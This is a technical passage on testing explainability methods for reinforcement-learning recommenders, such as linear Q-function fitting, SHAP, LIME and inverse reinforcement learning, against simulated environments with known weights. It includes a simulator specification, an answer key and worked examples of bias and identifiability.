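The weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 give an overall ranking, but it doesn't hold for every input, because the sine curve is steep near 0 and flat near 1. If x₁ drops from 1 to 0.99, the sum on the left changes by about 0.00006. If x₃ drops from 0.01 to 0, the sum changes by about 0.002, roughly 32 times as much. An explanation of the case where x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0.01 should therefore rank x₃ above x₁, even though x₃ has a quarter of the weight.

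For this reason Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure each input's influence on the trained model instead of using the three weights as the answer for individual cases. They divide each input's range into 100 intervals and lower one input by one interval. The altered case is still a point on the same grid, so the model never receives a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

### Design choices and what they can reveal

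When all the true weights are equal, as in the interpretability test of Yi and colleagues, any unevenness in an explanation is an error that is easy to see in a plot. But a method that ignored the model and gave every feature the same weight would also get the pattern right, and equal weights can't test whether a method ranks features correctly. They also put the lasso at a disadvantage, since none of the true weights is zero. XAI-Bench's linear datasets use the weights 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to one less than the number of features, so they can reveal errors in the order of the weights as well as their size.

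Features with zero weight show whether a method assigns importance to irrelevant features. The two simulations of Yi and colleagues have no such features. In the performance test, all the weights start out close to 1 or −1, so the test can't detect this error. In XAI-Bench, the linear rule has one feature with no effect, and the rule made of flat steps has two when there are five features.

Correlation between features makes their weights harder to tell apart. XAI-Bench sets the correlation between every pair of features to a single number, ρ, so a researcher can vary it while keeping the weights fixed. Liu and colleagues did this with a neural network trained on linear data. They measured each explanation method's faithfulness by replacing one feature at a time with the value predicted from the other features, then correlating the resulting changes in output with the weights the method assigned.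 Most methods scored above 0.9 out of 1 at ρ = 0, but LIME's score fell by as much as 90% at ρ = 0.99.

Some of that fall may come from the scoring method. With five features at ρ = 0.99, four of them predict the fifth to within about 0.11 standard deviations. The score then depends on the small part they don't predict, and an explanation of the feature's whole value need not match that part.

The performance test of Yi and colleagues has 20 user features but only 10 users, which produces an extreme form of correlation between the features. Other sets of 20 user weights would give each user exactly the same total as the true set does, and the log can't be used to tell them apart, however many sessions it contains. Ridge regression, one of the methods in the test, leaves the undetermined part of the weights at zero. Even with unlimited data, its estimate would typically be a distance of about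 0.37 from the true list of weights, when the whole list has length 1. The interpretability test has only 5 user features, so it doesn't have this problem if it also has 10 users. A simulated environment should have at least as many different users as user features, and preferably many more.

Including interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, tests whether one list of weights is an adequate explanation. In an XAI-Bench example with five features, the weights are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 when the features add up to a positive number, and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 otherwise. Each rule applies half the time, so the average weight of every feature is 2. An explanation of the model as a whole that reported five equal weights would be right on average but wrong about four of the five features in every case. Neither of Yi and colleagues' simulations includes interactions on purpose, though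 the rescaling introduces a mild one.

Changing the weights over time tests whether an explanation tracks the changes. In the performance test, the weights change modestly at every step and keep their signs. A sharper test would reverse the sign of one weight halfway through the session. Q weights can change even when the reward weights are constant, as the growing weights on the user features show. A researcher who sees an estimated weight drift across the steps therefore has to work out the correct Q weights before calling the drift an error.

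If a simulator is too noisy, a test's result depends mainly on the size of the log rather than on the method. In the performance test of Yi and colleagues, the features account for about 4% of the variation in the outcome if they all vary by similar amounts, and r_t and ε_t supply the rest. With 500 training sessions, the standard error of a least-squares weight at any one step is about 0.2, which is larger than the weights themselves at 0.12. Plain least squares is therefore bound to perform poorly, and methods that shrink weights towards zero have an advantage. The interpretability test is easier because its features account for about 17% of the variation, and the standard error is at most 0.1 against a weight of about 0.26. Running any simulator once without noise is a useful check for bugs, because a linear method should then recover linear weights exactly.

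Finally, the log has to contain enough different actions. Suppose the old policy in the two-step example always chose a equal to s. The reward s + 0.2a would then be 1.2s in every logged session, and the weights 1 and 0.2 would fit no better than 0 and 1.2. The theory of Yi and colleagues rules this out by assuming that every action has a probability of at least 1/μ in every situation. Their bound on the reward lost through estimation errors multiplies the error at step t by μ to the power t/2. With 30 videos, μ is at least 30, so the multiplier is at least 27,000 at step 6 and about 6 × 10¹⁴ at step 20. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Yi and colleagues don't specify how the policy that produced their log chose its videos, so it is hard to judge how well the log covers the possible choices.

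### A specification to implement

The following environment is small enough to program in an afternoon, and its Q weights are known exactly. Each session has three steps. The state consists of the viewer's engagement and screen brightness. Each clip has numerical values for topic match, sensationalism and thumbnail colour. Screen brightness and thumbnail colour have no effect.

1. Create 30 clips, drawing each of their three features at random between −1 and 1. Offer the same 30 clips at every step of every session.
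2. Start each session with an engagement drawn from a standard normal distribution.
3. At every step, set brightness to ρ × engagement + √(1 − ρ²) × a new standard normal draw. This gives brightness a correlation of about ρ with engagement.
4. Choose one of the 30 clips at random, each with the same probability.
5. Compute the reward as engagement + 0.5 × topic match + 0.2 × sensationalism + normal noise with standard deviation σ.
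6. Compute the next engagement as 0.5 × engagement − 0.4 × sensationalism + normal noise with standard deviation 0.8, which keeps its spread close to 1.
7. Save the state, the clip's features and the reward at each step. Generate 1,000 sessions for training and another 1,000 for testing.

The backward calculation gives the answer key.

| Feature | Reward weight | Q weight, step 1 | Q weight, step 2 | Q weight, step 3 |
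|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Screen brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensationalism | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Thumbnail colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two checks should come before any explanation method. The first is to set ρ, σ and the engagement noise to zero and run the chain of least-squares regressions backwards from step 3. The regressions should reproduce the Q weights in the table up to rounding. Each one needs a constant term to account for what the best next clip adds.

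The second check, which involves no learning, compares two copies of a session with identical random draws. One copy has sensationalism raised by 1 at the first step only, and both show the best available clip at each later step. The total reward in the altered copy should be lower by exactly 0.4, because the immediate reward rises by 0.2 but lower engagement reduces the reward by 0.4 at the second step and 0.2 at the third.

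After that, the researcher can change one setting at a time and see which explanations get worse. Useful values are 0.5 and 0.9 for ρ, and 0.5 for σ. To narrow the range of logged actions, the researcher can replace the random choice in nine cases out of ten with a rule that shows the most sensational clip whenever engagement is below zero. None of these changes alters the answer key. The backward calculation still works if the reward weights change from step to step, with each step's weights replacing the fixed ones.

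Adding an interaction term, 0.3 × engagement × topic match, to the reward makes the best clip depend on the viewer's engagement, so the table no longer applies, but the paired sessions from the second check still do. For any viewer and clip, the researcher can raise one feature slightly in one copy of the session, calculate the best later clips in both copies, and average the difference in total reward over many random draws. Dividing this average by the size of the change gives the correct local weight for that viewer and clip.

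## Estimating weights from transparent models and from observed choices

The coefficients of a linear Q-function describe the model exactly, but they can still give a biased description of the environment. The size and pattern of the bias depend on the fitting method.

### Five ways to fit a linear Q-function

Suppose newness and popularity have a correlation of 0.9 and an average squared value of 0.5 each. Their sum varies a lot between clips, while their difference hardly varies. The sum and the difference are each a direction, and a direction's eigenvalue, σ, is the average squared value along it when it is scaled to length 1. Here σ is 0.95 for the sum and 0.05 for the difference.

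Least squares estimates the weight along each direction by measuring how the target varies with it and multiplying by 1/σ. For the difference, this factor is 20, and it amplifies noise as well as signal. With 500 sessions and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.02 along the sum and 0.1 along the difference. The estimates are right on average, but those from any one log may split the weight badly between the two features.

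Yi and colleagues replace 1/σ with a filter, a formula that stays smaller than 1/σ when σ is small. They use the three filters below the first row.

| Method | Filter | Share of the true weight kept |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1/σ | 1 |
| Ridge regression with penalty λ | 1/(σ + λ) | σ/(σ + λ) |
| Gradient descent stopped after p steps | 1 + (1 − σ) + … + (1 − σ)^(p − 1) | 1 − (1 − σ)^p |
| Spectral cut-off with threshold λ | 1/σ if σ ≥ λ, otherwise 0 | 1 or 0 |

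Gradient descent starts with every weight at zero and moves towards the least-squares solution in small steps. It fits the high-variance directions first, so stopping early leaves the weights along the others partly shrunk towards zero. Spectral cut-off instead keeps each direction in full or drops it.

The lasso minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights, so it penalizes individual features instead of filtering directions.

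The next table shows the estimates each method would give with unlimited data. In the first case only newness affects the reward, and in the second both features do.

| Method | True weights (1, 0) | True weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.05 | 0.725, 0.225 | 0.475, 0.475 |
| Gradient descent, 10 steps | 0.701, 0.299 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| Spectral cut-off, λ = 0.1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.500, 0.500 |
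| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | 0.900, 0.000 | 0.447, 0.447 |

In the first case, all three filters give popularity a nonzero weight although its true weight is zero, and someone reading the cut-off coefficients would conclude that the two features matter equally. The lasso correctly gives popularity zero weight but underestimates the weight on newness. In the second case, gradient descent and cut-off are essentially exact, and the lasso has the largest error. The theory of Yi and colleagues assumes something close to the second case, namely that the true weights don't lie mainly along directions in which the features barely vary. That assumption may be reasonable for a real platform, but a simulator should also include cases that violate it.

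### A shrinkage example with 15 equal weights

In the interpretability test of Yi and colleagues, each of the 15 features has a true weight of 0.258. If these features, whose squares add up to 1, vary independently and by similar amounts, every direction has an eigenvalue of 1/15, or 0.067. A ridge penalty of 0.01 then gives

0.258 × 0.067 / (0.067 + 0.01) ≈ 0.224

Every weight comes out 13% too small, but the ranking doesn't change. Thirty steps of gradient descent have almost the same effect, giving an estimate of 0.226. Spectral cut-off would keep all 15 weights at full size if its threshold were below 0.067 and set them all to zero if it were above.

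The coefficient of 0.224 describes the fitted model exactly, but it is 0.034 below the true weight.

Ridge regression understates every weight even with the penalty that gives the most accurate estimates. In this test, a least-squares weight has a standard error of about 0.1, so its expected squared error is 0.0100. The best possible ridge penalty here, 0.01, lowers the standard error to 0.087 and the expected squared error, including the bias, to 0.0087.

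Ridge also shrinks weights where the log is very informative, a weakness that Yi and colleagues call saturation. Along the sum of newness and popularity, for example, a penalty of 0.05 removes 5% of the weight, while ten steps of gradient descent remove less than a trillionth of it and cut-off removes nothing. This may help explain why gradient descent and cut-off had a smaller parameter gap (an overall distance from the true weights) than ridge, least squares and the lasso in the performance test.

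All of these methods except least squares need a setting for λ or p. For their three filters, Yi and colleagues propose an automatic rule that starts with a weak penalty, strengthens it gradually, and stops when two successive estimates differ by more than noise should cause. They say this removes the need for manual tuning, but the stopping threshold contains a constant that still has to be chosen. The constant is at least 8 in their theory, but in the experiments they set it to between 0.000005 and 0.0001, with a different value for each filter. They kept the same values on two real datasets, which suggests that the settings carry over.

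### Errors passed back from later steps

To separate ordinary regression error from the error that later steps pass back along the chain, Yi and colleagues define two hypothetical estimates. The perfect-target estimate uses the true weights of the next step to build its targets. The noise-free estimate uses the same targets with the random noise removed. Then

estimated − true = (noise-free − true) + (perfect-target − noise-free) + (estimated − perfect-target)

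The first bracket is the bias from shrinkage, the second is the variance from noise, and the third is the error passed back from later steps. A stronger penalty increases the bias and reduces the variance. Its effect on the third is mixed, because that error partly rises and falls with the variance and also accumulates over the steps. In a simulator with known Q weights, a researcher can compute the two hypothetical estimates and measure each part directly, which is impossible on real data.

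The three-step environment from the end of the previous section shows how the errors build up. Suppose a penalty shrinks every weight by 10% at every step, and the log is large enough that noise is negligible.

| Feature | Step 3: true, estimated | Step 2: true, estimated | Step 1: true, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1.0, 0.90 | 1.5, 1.31 | 1.75, 1.49 |
| Sensationalism | 0.2, 0.18 | −0.2, −0.14 | −0.4, −0.29 |

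The shortfall for engagement grows from 10% to 13% and then 15%. For sensationalism, it jumps to 28% at the two earlier steps. The sensationalism weight at those steps is a small immediate gain minus a larger later loss, and the understated engagement weight makes that loss look smaller than it is. A reader of the coefficients would underestimate the harm from sensational clips, and most of that error comes from the later regressions.

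Yi and colleagues prove their error bounds for a weighted distance that counts errors less along directions with little variation. This distance suits predictions, but it can be small even when the explanation is bad. In the first case of the newness example, spectral cut-off gets both weights wrong by 0.5, yet its predictions are typically off by only 0.16.

Confidence intervals would show how much of a deviation is noise, but the usual ones can fail if the logging policy was learning while it collected the data. Syrgkanis and Zhan (2023), in *Post Reinforcement Learning Inference*, study this problem for linear treatment effects estimated backwards from the last stage. The amount of information in each session changes with the policy, and in their simulations the standard intervals were either too narrow or too wide. Reweighting the sessions to even out the variance brought the coverage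 close to the intended level. A simulator that picks actions by a fixed rule avoids the problem.

### When the log contains only choices

Sometimes the analyst has only a record of decisions, such as the clips an editor picked or the tests a doctor ordered, without a readable model or a record of rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function behind such decisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two basic obstacles. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and the inference needs a model of how people turn rewards into choices, but no such model is entirely accurate.

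The simplest ambiguity is scale. Scored only on topic match and newness, the two clips from the first section are (0.9, 0.2) for clip A and (0.4, 0.9) for clip B. With weights of (2, 1), clip A scores 2.0 and clip B scores 1.7. With weights of (4, 2), they score 4.0 and 3.4. Doubling both weights doubles every score, so it can't change any choice, and neither can multiplying both weights by any other positive number.

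A researcher should therefore normalize both the true and the estimated weights before comparing them, for example by dividing each set by the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

| Weights | Choice | Distance from (2, 1) | Normalized weights | Distance after normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | A | 0 | (0.894, 0.447) | 0 |
| (4, 2) | A | 2.24 | (0.894, 0.447) | 0 |
| (1, 2) | B | 1.41 | (0.447, 0.894) | 0.63 |

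Without normalizing, (1, 2) looks closer to the true weights than (4, 2), even though (1, 2) leads to a different choice. Another way to normalize is to divide every weight by the absolute value of one reference weight, provided that weight isn't close to zero. Dividing by the signed value would make (−2, −1) look identical to (2, 1), even though it reverses every preference.

Normalizing also hides uniform shrinkage. Fifteen weights of 0.224 and fifteen weights of 0.258 become the same list, so this comparison suits questions about choices but not about the size of an effect.

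Noisy choices seem to reveal the scale, because a chooser with large weights makes fewer mistakes. In a common model, the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−score difference / noise scale))

Weights of (2, 1) with a noise scale of 1 and weights of (4, 2) with a noise scale of 2 both give clip A a probability of 57%. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses the same equivalence to rescale features, adjusting the noise setting to match. The overall size of the weights returned by software that fixes the noise scale at 1 is therefore a convention. Transport researchers also face this issue. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), weights on time and cost support an estimate of what travellers would pay to save time only after the analyst has normalized the scale, and only if unrecorded influences on the choice are unrelated to time and cost.

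If the chooser never makes mistakes, a finite set of choices gives a range of possible weights instead of a single answer. Choosing A over B implies that topic match has more than 1.4 times the weight of newness, assuming both weights are positive. If another choice implies that this ratio is below 2.5, every ratio between 1.4 and 2.5 fits the log equally well. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses this geometry to learn weights from people's preferences. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the result is the whole remaining region. In a simulator test, an estimate inside this region may differ from the true weights, but it fits all the choices, so they are no evidence against it.

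### Which rewards behaviour can identify

When choices affect later situations, observed choices leave more than the scale of the weights ambiguous. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme case, a reward that is the same for every action in every state. Such a reward is consistent with any log because it makes all behaviour optimal. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out a less extreme problem, that a policy depends only on differences between the available actions. In the first section's example, viewer activity added 1.60 to both clips. Its Q weight of 2.0 could have been 0 or 50 without changing any recommendation, so a comparison based on choices should leave that weight out.

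Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. They assume that the policy chooses at random, with higher probabilities for actions with higher Q, and that the analyst knows these probabilities perfectly. The rewards that fit are then those of the form

reward = noise scale × log(probability of the action) + v(state) − discount factor × average v(next state)

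The discount factor is a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. The function v can assign any number to each state, and every choice of v gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves 10 unknowns, the value of v in each state. More data can't determine them, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses.

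It can even reverse the sign of a weight. In the two-step session from the previous section, the reward was s + 0.2a, where s is engagement and a is 1 for a sensational clip, and the next engagement was 0.5s − 0.4a. If we add the next engagement to each step's reward and subtract the current engagement, counting engagement after the session as zero, the first reward becomes 0.5s − 0.2a and the second becomes 0.2a. The session's total falls by the starting engagement, which no choice can affect, so the best choices stay the same. But the first reward's weight on sensationalism changes from 0.2 to −0.2.

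A researcher can resolve this ambiguity by knowing the noise scale and that the reward weights are the same at both steps. The researcher can then infer a weight of 0.2 on sensationalism from choices at the second step, and a Q weight of −0.2 from choices at the first. The difference of −0.4 must come from the later loss of engagement. Since a sensational clip lowers engagement by 0.4, engagement must have a reward weight of 1. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which this kind of reasoning works. They also show that watching the same agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to an added constant.

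*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows a similar limit in a setting where every task adds a known reward to the agent's unknown one. Two unknown rewards lead to the same best policies in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant, and setting the reward of one reference state to zero removes that constant. The known rewards also fix the scale of the unknown one, since it can be measured against them.

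*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for linear rewards, behaviour can't identify changes in the weights along directions in which the optimal value has zero curvature. These directions form the kernel of the Hessian. In a simulator, a researcher can compute them and remove them from both the true and the estimated weights before measuring error.

### A learned reward with the wrong values

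Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) showed in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that a reward's values may reveal little about the resulting policy. They trained a neural network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. Its predictions followed a different rule, giving about 0 if a goal was visible in the next image and about 1 if none was. This worked because the agent covers the goal when it arrives.

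The researchers then put goals in both corners. One goal was now always visible, so the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values otherwise. But policies trained on these values earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the correct ones. A direct comparison of the values would have shown a large error, even though that error had almost no effect on behaviour.

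That was partly luck. Michaud and colleagues describe a hypothetical object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the agent would earn nothing. Similar behaviour in one environment is therefore weak evidence that a reward is right, which fits the formal result that identifying a reward requires several environments.

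### A simulated doctor with a wrong belief

All of these results assume that the analyst knows how the chooser sees the situation. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the chooser is mistaken. Their method, INTERPOLE, explains decisions without a reward. From the log, it jointly estimates how the chooser updates beliefs after each observation and which beliefs lead to which actions.

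In the first simulated environment, DIAG, a patient is either healthy or ill, and the doctor initially puts the probability of illness at 50%. At each step, the doctor can order another test or stop and give a diagnosis. The test misses 40% of ill patients and wrongly flags 40% of healthy ones, and the doctor knows these error rates. The second environment, BIAS, is the same except that the doctor believes the test misses only 20% of ill patients.

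Because Hüyük and colleagues programmed the doctor, they could compare each explanation with the doctor's actual beliefs and decision rule. Belief mismatch and policy mismatch measure how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones, and stopping-time error measures how inaccurately the method predicts when the doctor stops testing. Lower is better for all three, and the table gives the mismatches in thousandths.

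| Method | DIAG: belief, policy, stopping time | BIAS: belief, policy, stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | 0.6, 0.8, 5.38 | 3.8, 1.8, 2.14 |
| Neural network that imitates actions | none, 6.7, 5.91 | none, 191.8, 2.22 |
| Test accuracy first, then decision rule | 42.7, 47.9, 6.34 | 83.2, 125.4, 3.80 |
| Test accuracy first, then reward | 42.7, 62.1, 6.41 | 83.2, 144.0, 3.46 |
| Test accuracy and reward together | 26.1, 2.1, 5.42 | 84.9, 62.8, 3.12 |

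In BIAS, the neural network predicted the stopping time about as well as INTERPOLE, but the network's policy mismatch was roughly 100 times as large. A test of predicted behaviour alone would have missed most of this difference.

A wrong assumption about the simulated doctor's beliefs distorts the estimate of its decision threshold. The doctor tends to declare a patient healthy after two negative tests. INTERPOLE correctly estimated that the doctor's threshold is about 90% confidence, while the method that first estimates the test's real accuracy put it at about 70%. The doctor thinks a negative result is three times as likely for a healthy patient (60% against 20%), so by Bayes' rule two of them give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. With the real error rates, a negative result is only 1.5 times as likely, and two give odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%. An auditor who relied on the lower figure would call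 the doctor reckless, when the doctor is cautious but misinformed about the test.

The comparison favours INTERPOLE in one respect, since the simulated doctor follows the same kind of belief model that INTERPOLE fits. In BIAS, Hüyük and colleagues also gave INTERPOLE the doctor's initial belief, because they had found during training that different combinations of initial belief and test accuracy could explain the same data. For instance, a doctor who knows the real error rates but starts out 80% sure that the patient is healthy also reaches 90% after two negative tests.

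## Converting SHAP and LIME output into comparable weights

The coefficients of a linear Q-function are directly comparable with the true weights, but SHAP and LIME output is in different units and must be converted first. Without the right conversion, even a perfect explanation can look badly distorted.

### Why a SHAP value is not a weight

On the video platform, a weight is the number of extra finished clips the policy expects per unit of a feature. A SHAP value is the number of finished clips a feature adds to one prediction, compared with the average prediction.

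The formula of Lundberg and Lee for a linear model with independent features connects the two. Revealing a feature replaces its average value with its actual value in the weighted sum, and the resulting shift is the same whichever features came earlier:

SHAP value = weight × (feature value − average value)

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives this proof in full. Chen and colleagues add that interventional SHAP gives the same formula for a linear model even when the features are correlated.

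In the interpretability test of Yi and colleagues, the squares of the 15 features add up to 1, and each true weight is about 0.258. If the features average zero, their average absolute value is about 0.21. If a network learned the weights exactly and the SHAP values were computed without error, each feature's average absolute SHAP value would be 0.258 × 0.21, or about 0.054. Plotted alongside the true weights, these correct values would look almost five times too small.

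Analysts usually average absolute SHAP values because the signed values cancel out, but this removes the sign of the weight. In the example from the first section, newness has a weight of 1.0 and SHAP values of −0.3 for clip A and +0.4 for clip B. With a weight of −1.0, the SHAP values would be +0.3 and −0.4. The average absolute value is 0.35 in both cases, so it can't show whether newness raises or lowers a clip's score.

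### Recovering the weight from a slope

According to the formula, a plot of a feature's SHAP values against its actual values is a straight line, and the slope of this line is the weight. Clip A has a newness of 0.2 and clip B has 0.9, so the slope is (0.4 + 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 1.0. With many predictions, a least-squares regression gives the slope:

estimated weight = covariance of SHAP value and feature value / variance of feature value

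Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average would also work for an exactly linear model. For any other model, it gives unstable results when the feature is close to its average, because the divisor is nearly zero.

The next table shows what several conversions would give for a perfect explanation of a model with 15 weights of equal size.

| Conversion | True weight 0.258 | True weight −0.258 |
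|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute SHAP value | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Share of the total of these averages | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| These averages, rescaled so that their squares add up to 1 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Slope of SHAP value on feature value | 0.258 | −0.258 |

Rescaling gives the right size here only because the squares of the true weights also add up to 1. It would give 0.258 even if the network had learned weights half as large.

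Yi and colleagues plot weights from SHAP explanations of two opaque models, a neural network and a kernel method, on the same graph as the true weights. They don't say how they converted the SHAP values, either in their account of the experiment or in their appendix on its set-up. The distance between the SHAP curves and the true weights could therefore come partly from a difference in units. The conversion could also make the curves uneven. If this test has 10 users, like the larger one, the spread of a user feature would typically vary by about a quarter from one feature to the next. Average absolute SHAP values would vary with it, although the weights are all equal. The slope avoids this problem because it divides by the variance of the feature.

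For a nonlinear model, the slope is only a summary, and one number per feature isn't enough when features interact. When the features are independent, the slope equals the coefficient from an ordinary regression of the model's output on the features. This is because the SHAP values for a prediction add up to the output minus its average, and the other features' SHAP values average zero at every value of newness, so only the SHAP value of newness can make the average output change with newness. A researcher can use this regression to check the conversion, and someone who only wants one overall weight per feature can use it instead of SHAP.

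Observational SHAP needs more care. Suppose newness has a weight of 1 and popularity has a weight of 0, and the two features have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9. With both features measured from their averages, the SHAP values are

newness: newness − 0.45 × popularity

popularity: 0.45 × popularity

The slopes are then about 0.60 for newness and 0.45 for popularity, even though popularity has no weight in the model. Interventional SHAP gives slopes of 1 and 0, which are the model's weights.

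### What LIME gives for a linear function

Before fitting its linear model, LIME's software for tabular data by default divides each feature into four bins with equal numbers of training examples. It then replaces the feature with a yes-or-no variable for whether a sample falls in the same bin as the input. The coefficient therefore measures the effect of being in that bin, such as "newness is between 0.5 and 0.7", whereas a weight measures the effect of one more unit of newness.

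*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives LIME's coefficients for a linear function, assuming that LIME draws many samples from a normal distribution. Each coefficient is then the corresponding weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the bin, the input and the kernel width, which controls how quickly a sample's influence falls with its distance from the input.

With a very large kernel width, the factor is the feature's average inside the bin minus its average outside. For a feature with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, their formula gives these coefficients:

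| Feature value | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|
| Below −0.67 | −1.69 |
| −0.67 to 0 | −0.43 |
| 0 to 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Above 0.67 | 1.69 |

The weight is 1 in every row, so the differences come entirely from the bins. LIME would also give coefficients of about ±0.03 and ±0.11 for a perfect model in the equal-weights test of Yi and colleagues, even though the features all have a weight of 0.258. Even the ranking of the features would depend on which bins the viewer and clip fell in.

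Narrowing LIME's kernel can reduce a feature's coefficient to zero or reverse its sign. If the feature's value is 0.6, the coefficient is 0.29 at a kernel width of 2, zero at a width of 0.88, and −0.25 at a width of 0.5. A narrow kernel gives the most weight to samples near the top of the bin and just above it, so the weighted average outside the bin can equal or exceed the average inside.

That analysis measures distance with the feature values, while the standard software only counts how many features fall outside the input's bins. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg studied the standard version and reached a similar conclusion for linear functions. Each coefficient is proportional to its feature's weight, and features that the model doesn't use get zero, apart from sampling noise. In this version, the kernel width cancels out for a linear function, so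 a feature can't disappear in the way just described. But an explanation jumps when an input crosses the edge of a bin, and LIME can produce misleading artefacts on models built from decision trees.

The simplest fix is to turn off LIME's binning. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME then recovers the exact weights of a linear function, given enough independent samples. The proof uses features with a standard deviation of 1. If the software rescales features to that standard deviation before fitting, the researcher has to divide each coefficient by the feature's original standard deviation. In Yi and colleagues' test, a correct coefficient on the rescaled feature would be 0.067, and dividing it by the original standard deviation of 0.258 gives the true weight, which is also 0.258.

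For a nonlinear model, LIME's coefficients depend on the kernel width even without bins. Suppose a score is the square of a normally distributed feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At a feature value of 1, the score's actual slope is 2. If LIME draws its samples from the feature's overall distribution, its coefficient is 2 / (1 + kernel width²), which is 1.6 at a width of 0.5, 1.0 at a width of 1, and 0.2 at a width of 3. Two researchers who use different widths would report different weights for the same model and input.

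Text needs a different conversion. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that for a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 × the word's weight × its feature value, a score based on how often the word occurs. The coefficient is therefore more like a SHAP value than a weight, so the researcher has to divide it by both 1.36 and the feature value to estimate the weight.

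### Choosing the output to explain

A SHAP value or a LIME coefficient refers to a particular output. For a policy, that output could be a Q-value, the probability of an action or the return, which is the total reward from that point on. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, by Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, gives separate Shapley calculations for behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

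One example is a vehicle that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left. The vehicle loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for reaching the destination. A left turn at the first junction would have led to the destination by an equally long route.

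| Output at the first junction | Both features known | Neither known | Credit for direction | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: estimate of the return | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign affects the turn but not the return, because both routes are equally good. The prediction gets negative credit because recognizing the first junction lowers the estimated remaining return to 8 from 8.5, the average of 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second.

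To explain an outcome, Beechey and colleagues calculate what would happen if the agent couldn't see some features in one state and behaved normally everywhere else. In another example, an agent playing noughts and crosses has to block its opponent's winning move. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them might lose. All the squares get zero credit for the prediction, because with optimal play every position leads to a draw. The two explanations can therefore differ without either being wrong.

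For a comparison with known Q weights, SHAP or LIME should explain the Q-value. Beechey and colleagues develop their formulas for the value of a state and note that the same approach works for Q-values. A correct explanation of the action probability can look wrong when compared with Q weights. In the first section's example, it would assign zero to viewer activity, although the Q weight is 2.0.

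The network's design also affects which features have weights. Yi and colleagues include the proposed clip's features among the Q-function's inputs, so each action feature has a weight. Many networks instead take only the state as input and have a separate output for each clip. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that the linear SHAP formula then applies to each output separately. In the three-step environment specified earlier, a perfect network of this kind would have 30 outputs at the first step, each with a slope of 1.75 on engagement. It would have no slope for sensationalism, which isn't an input. The researcher would have to recover that weight by regressing the 30 outputs for a single viewer on the clips' features.

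The choice of SHAP version also affects the credits for a policy's features. The credits in the table come from the observational version, which splits the credit for the turn equally because either feature is enough to identify the junction. If the vehicle only reads the arrow, interventional SHAP gives direction the full 0.5 and distance nothing. Beechey and colleagues prefer the observational version because the interventional one can combine features into impossible states, such as a sign that points right and shows 2 miles. This is a drawback if the network has never seen such states. But interventional SHAP is still better for comparing weights, because its slopes match the weights of a linear model. A simulator can also avoid much of the problem by generating features that vary independently.

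### Explaining a surrogate instead of the policy

Some methods don't explain the policy directly. They train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the policy and then explain the surrogate. This adds another possible source of error:

estimated − true = (policy − true) + (surrogate − policy) + (estimated − surrogate)

Here, "policy" and "surrogate" stand for the weights that each model actually uses. The middle term is zero only if the surrogate uses the features in the same way as the policy, and choosing the same actions doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a policy shows a sensational clip whenever engagement is below average, and screen brightness has a correlation of 0.99 with engagement. A surrogate that used only brightness would choose the same kind of clip in about 95% of cases. A flawless SHAP explanation of this surrogate would attribute every choice to brightness, although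 the policy doesn't use it. With enough data, a surrogate would probably learn the right rule in a case this simple, but 95% agreement wouldn't prove that it had.

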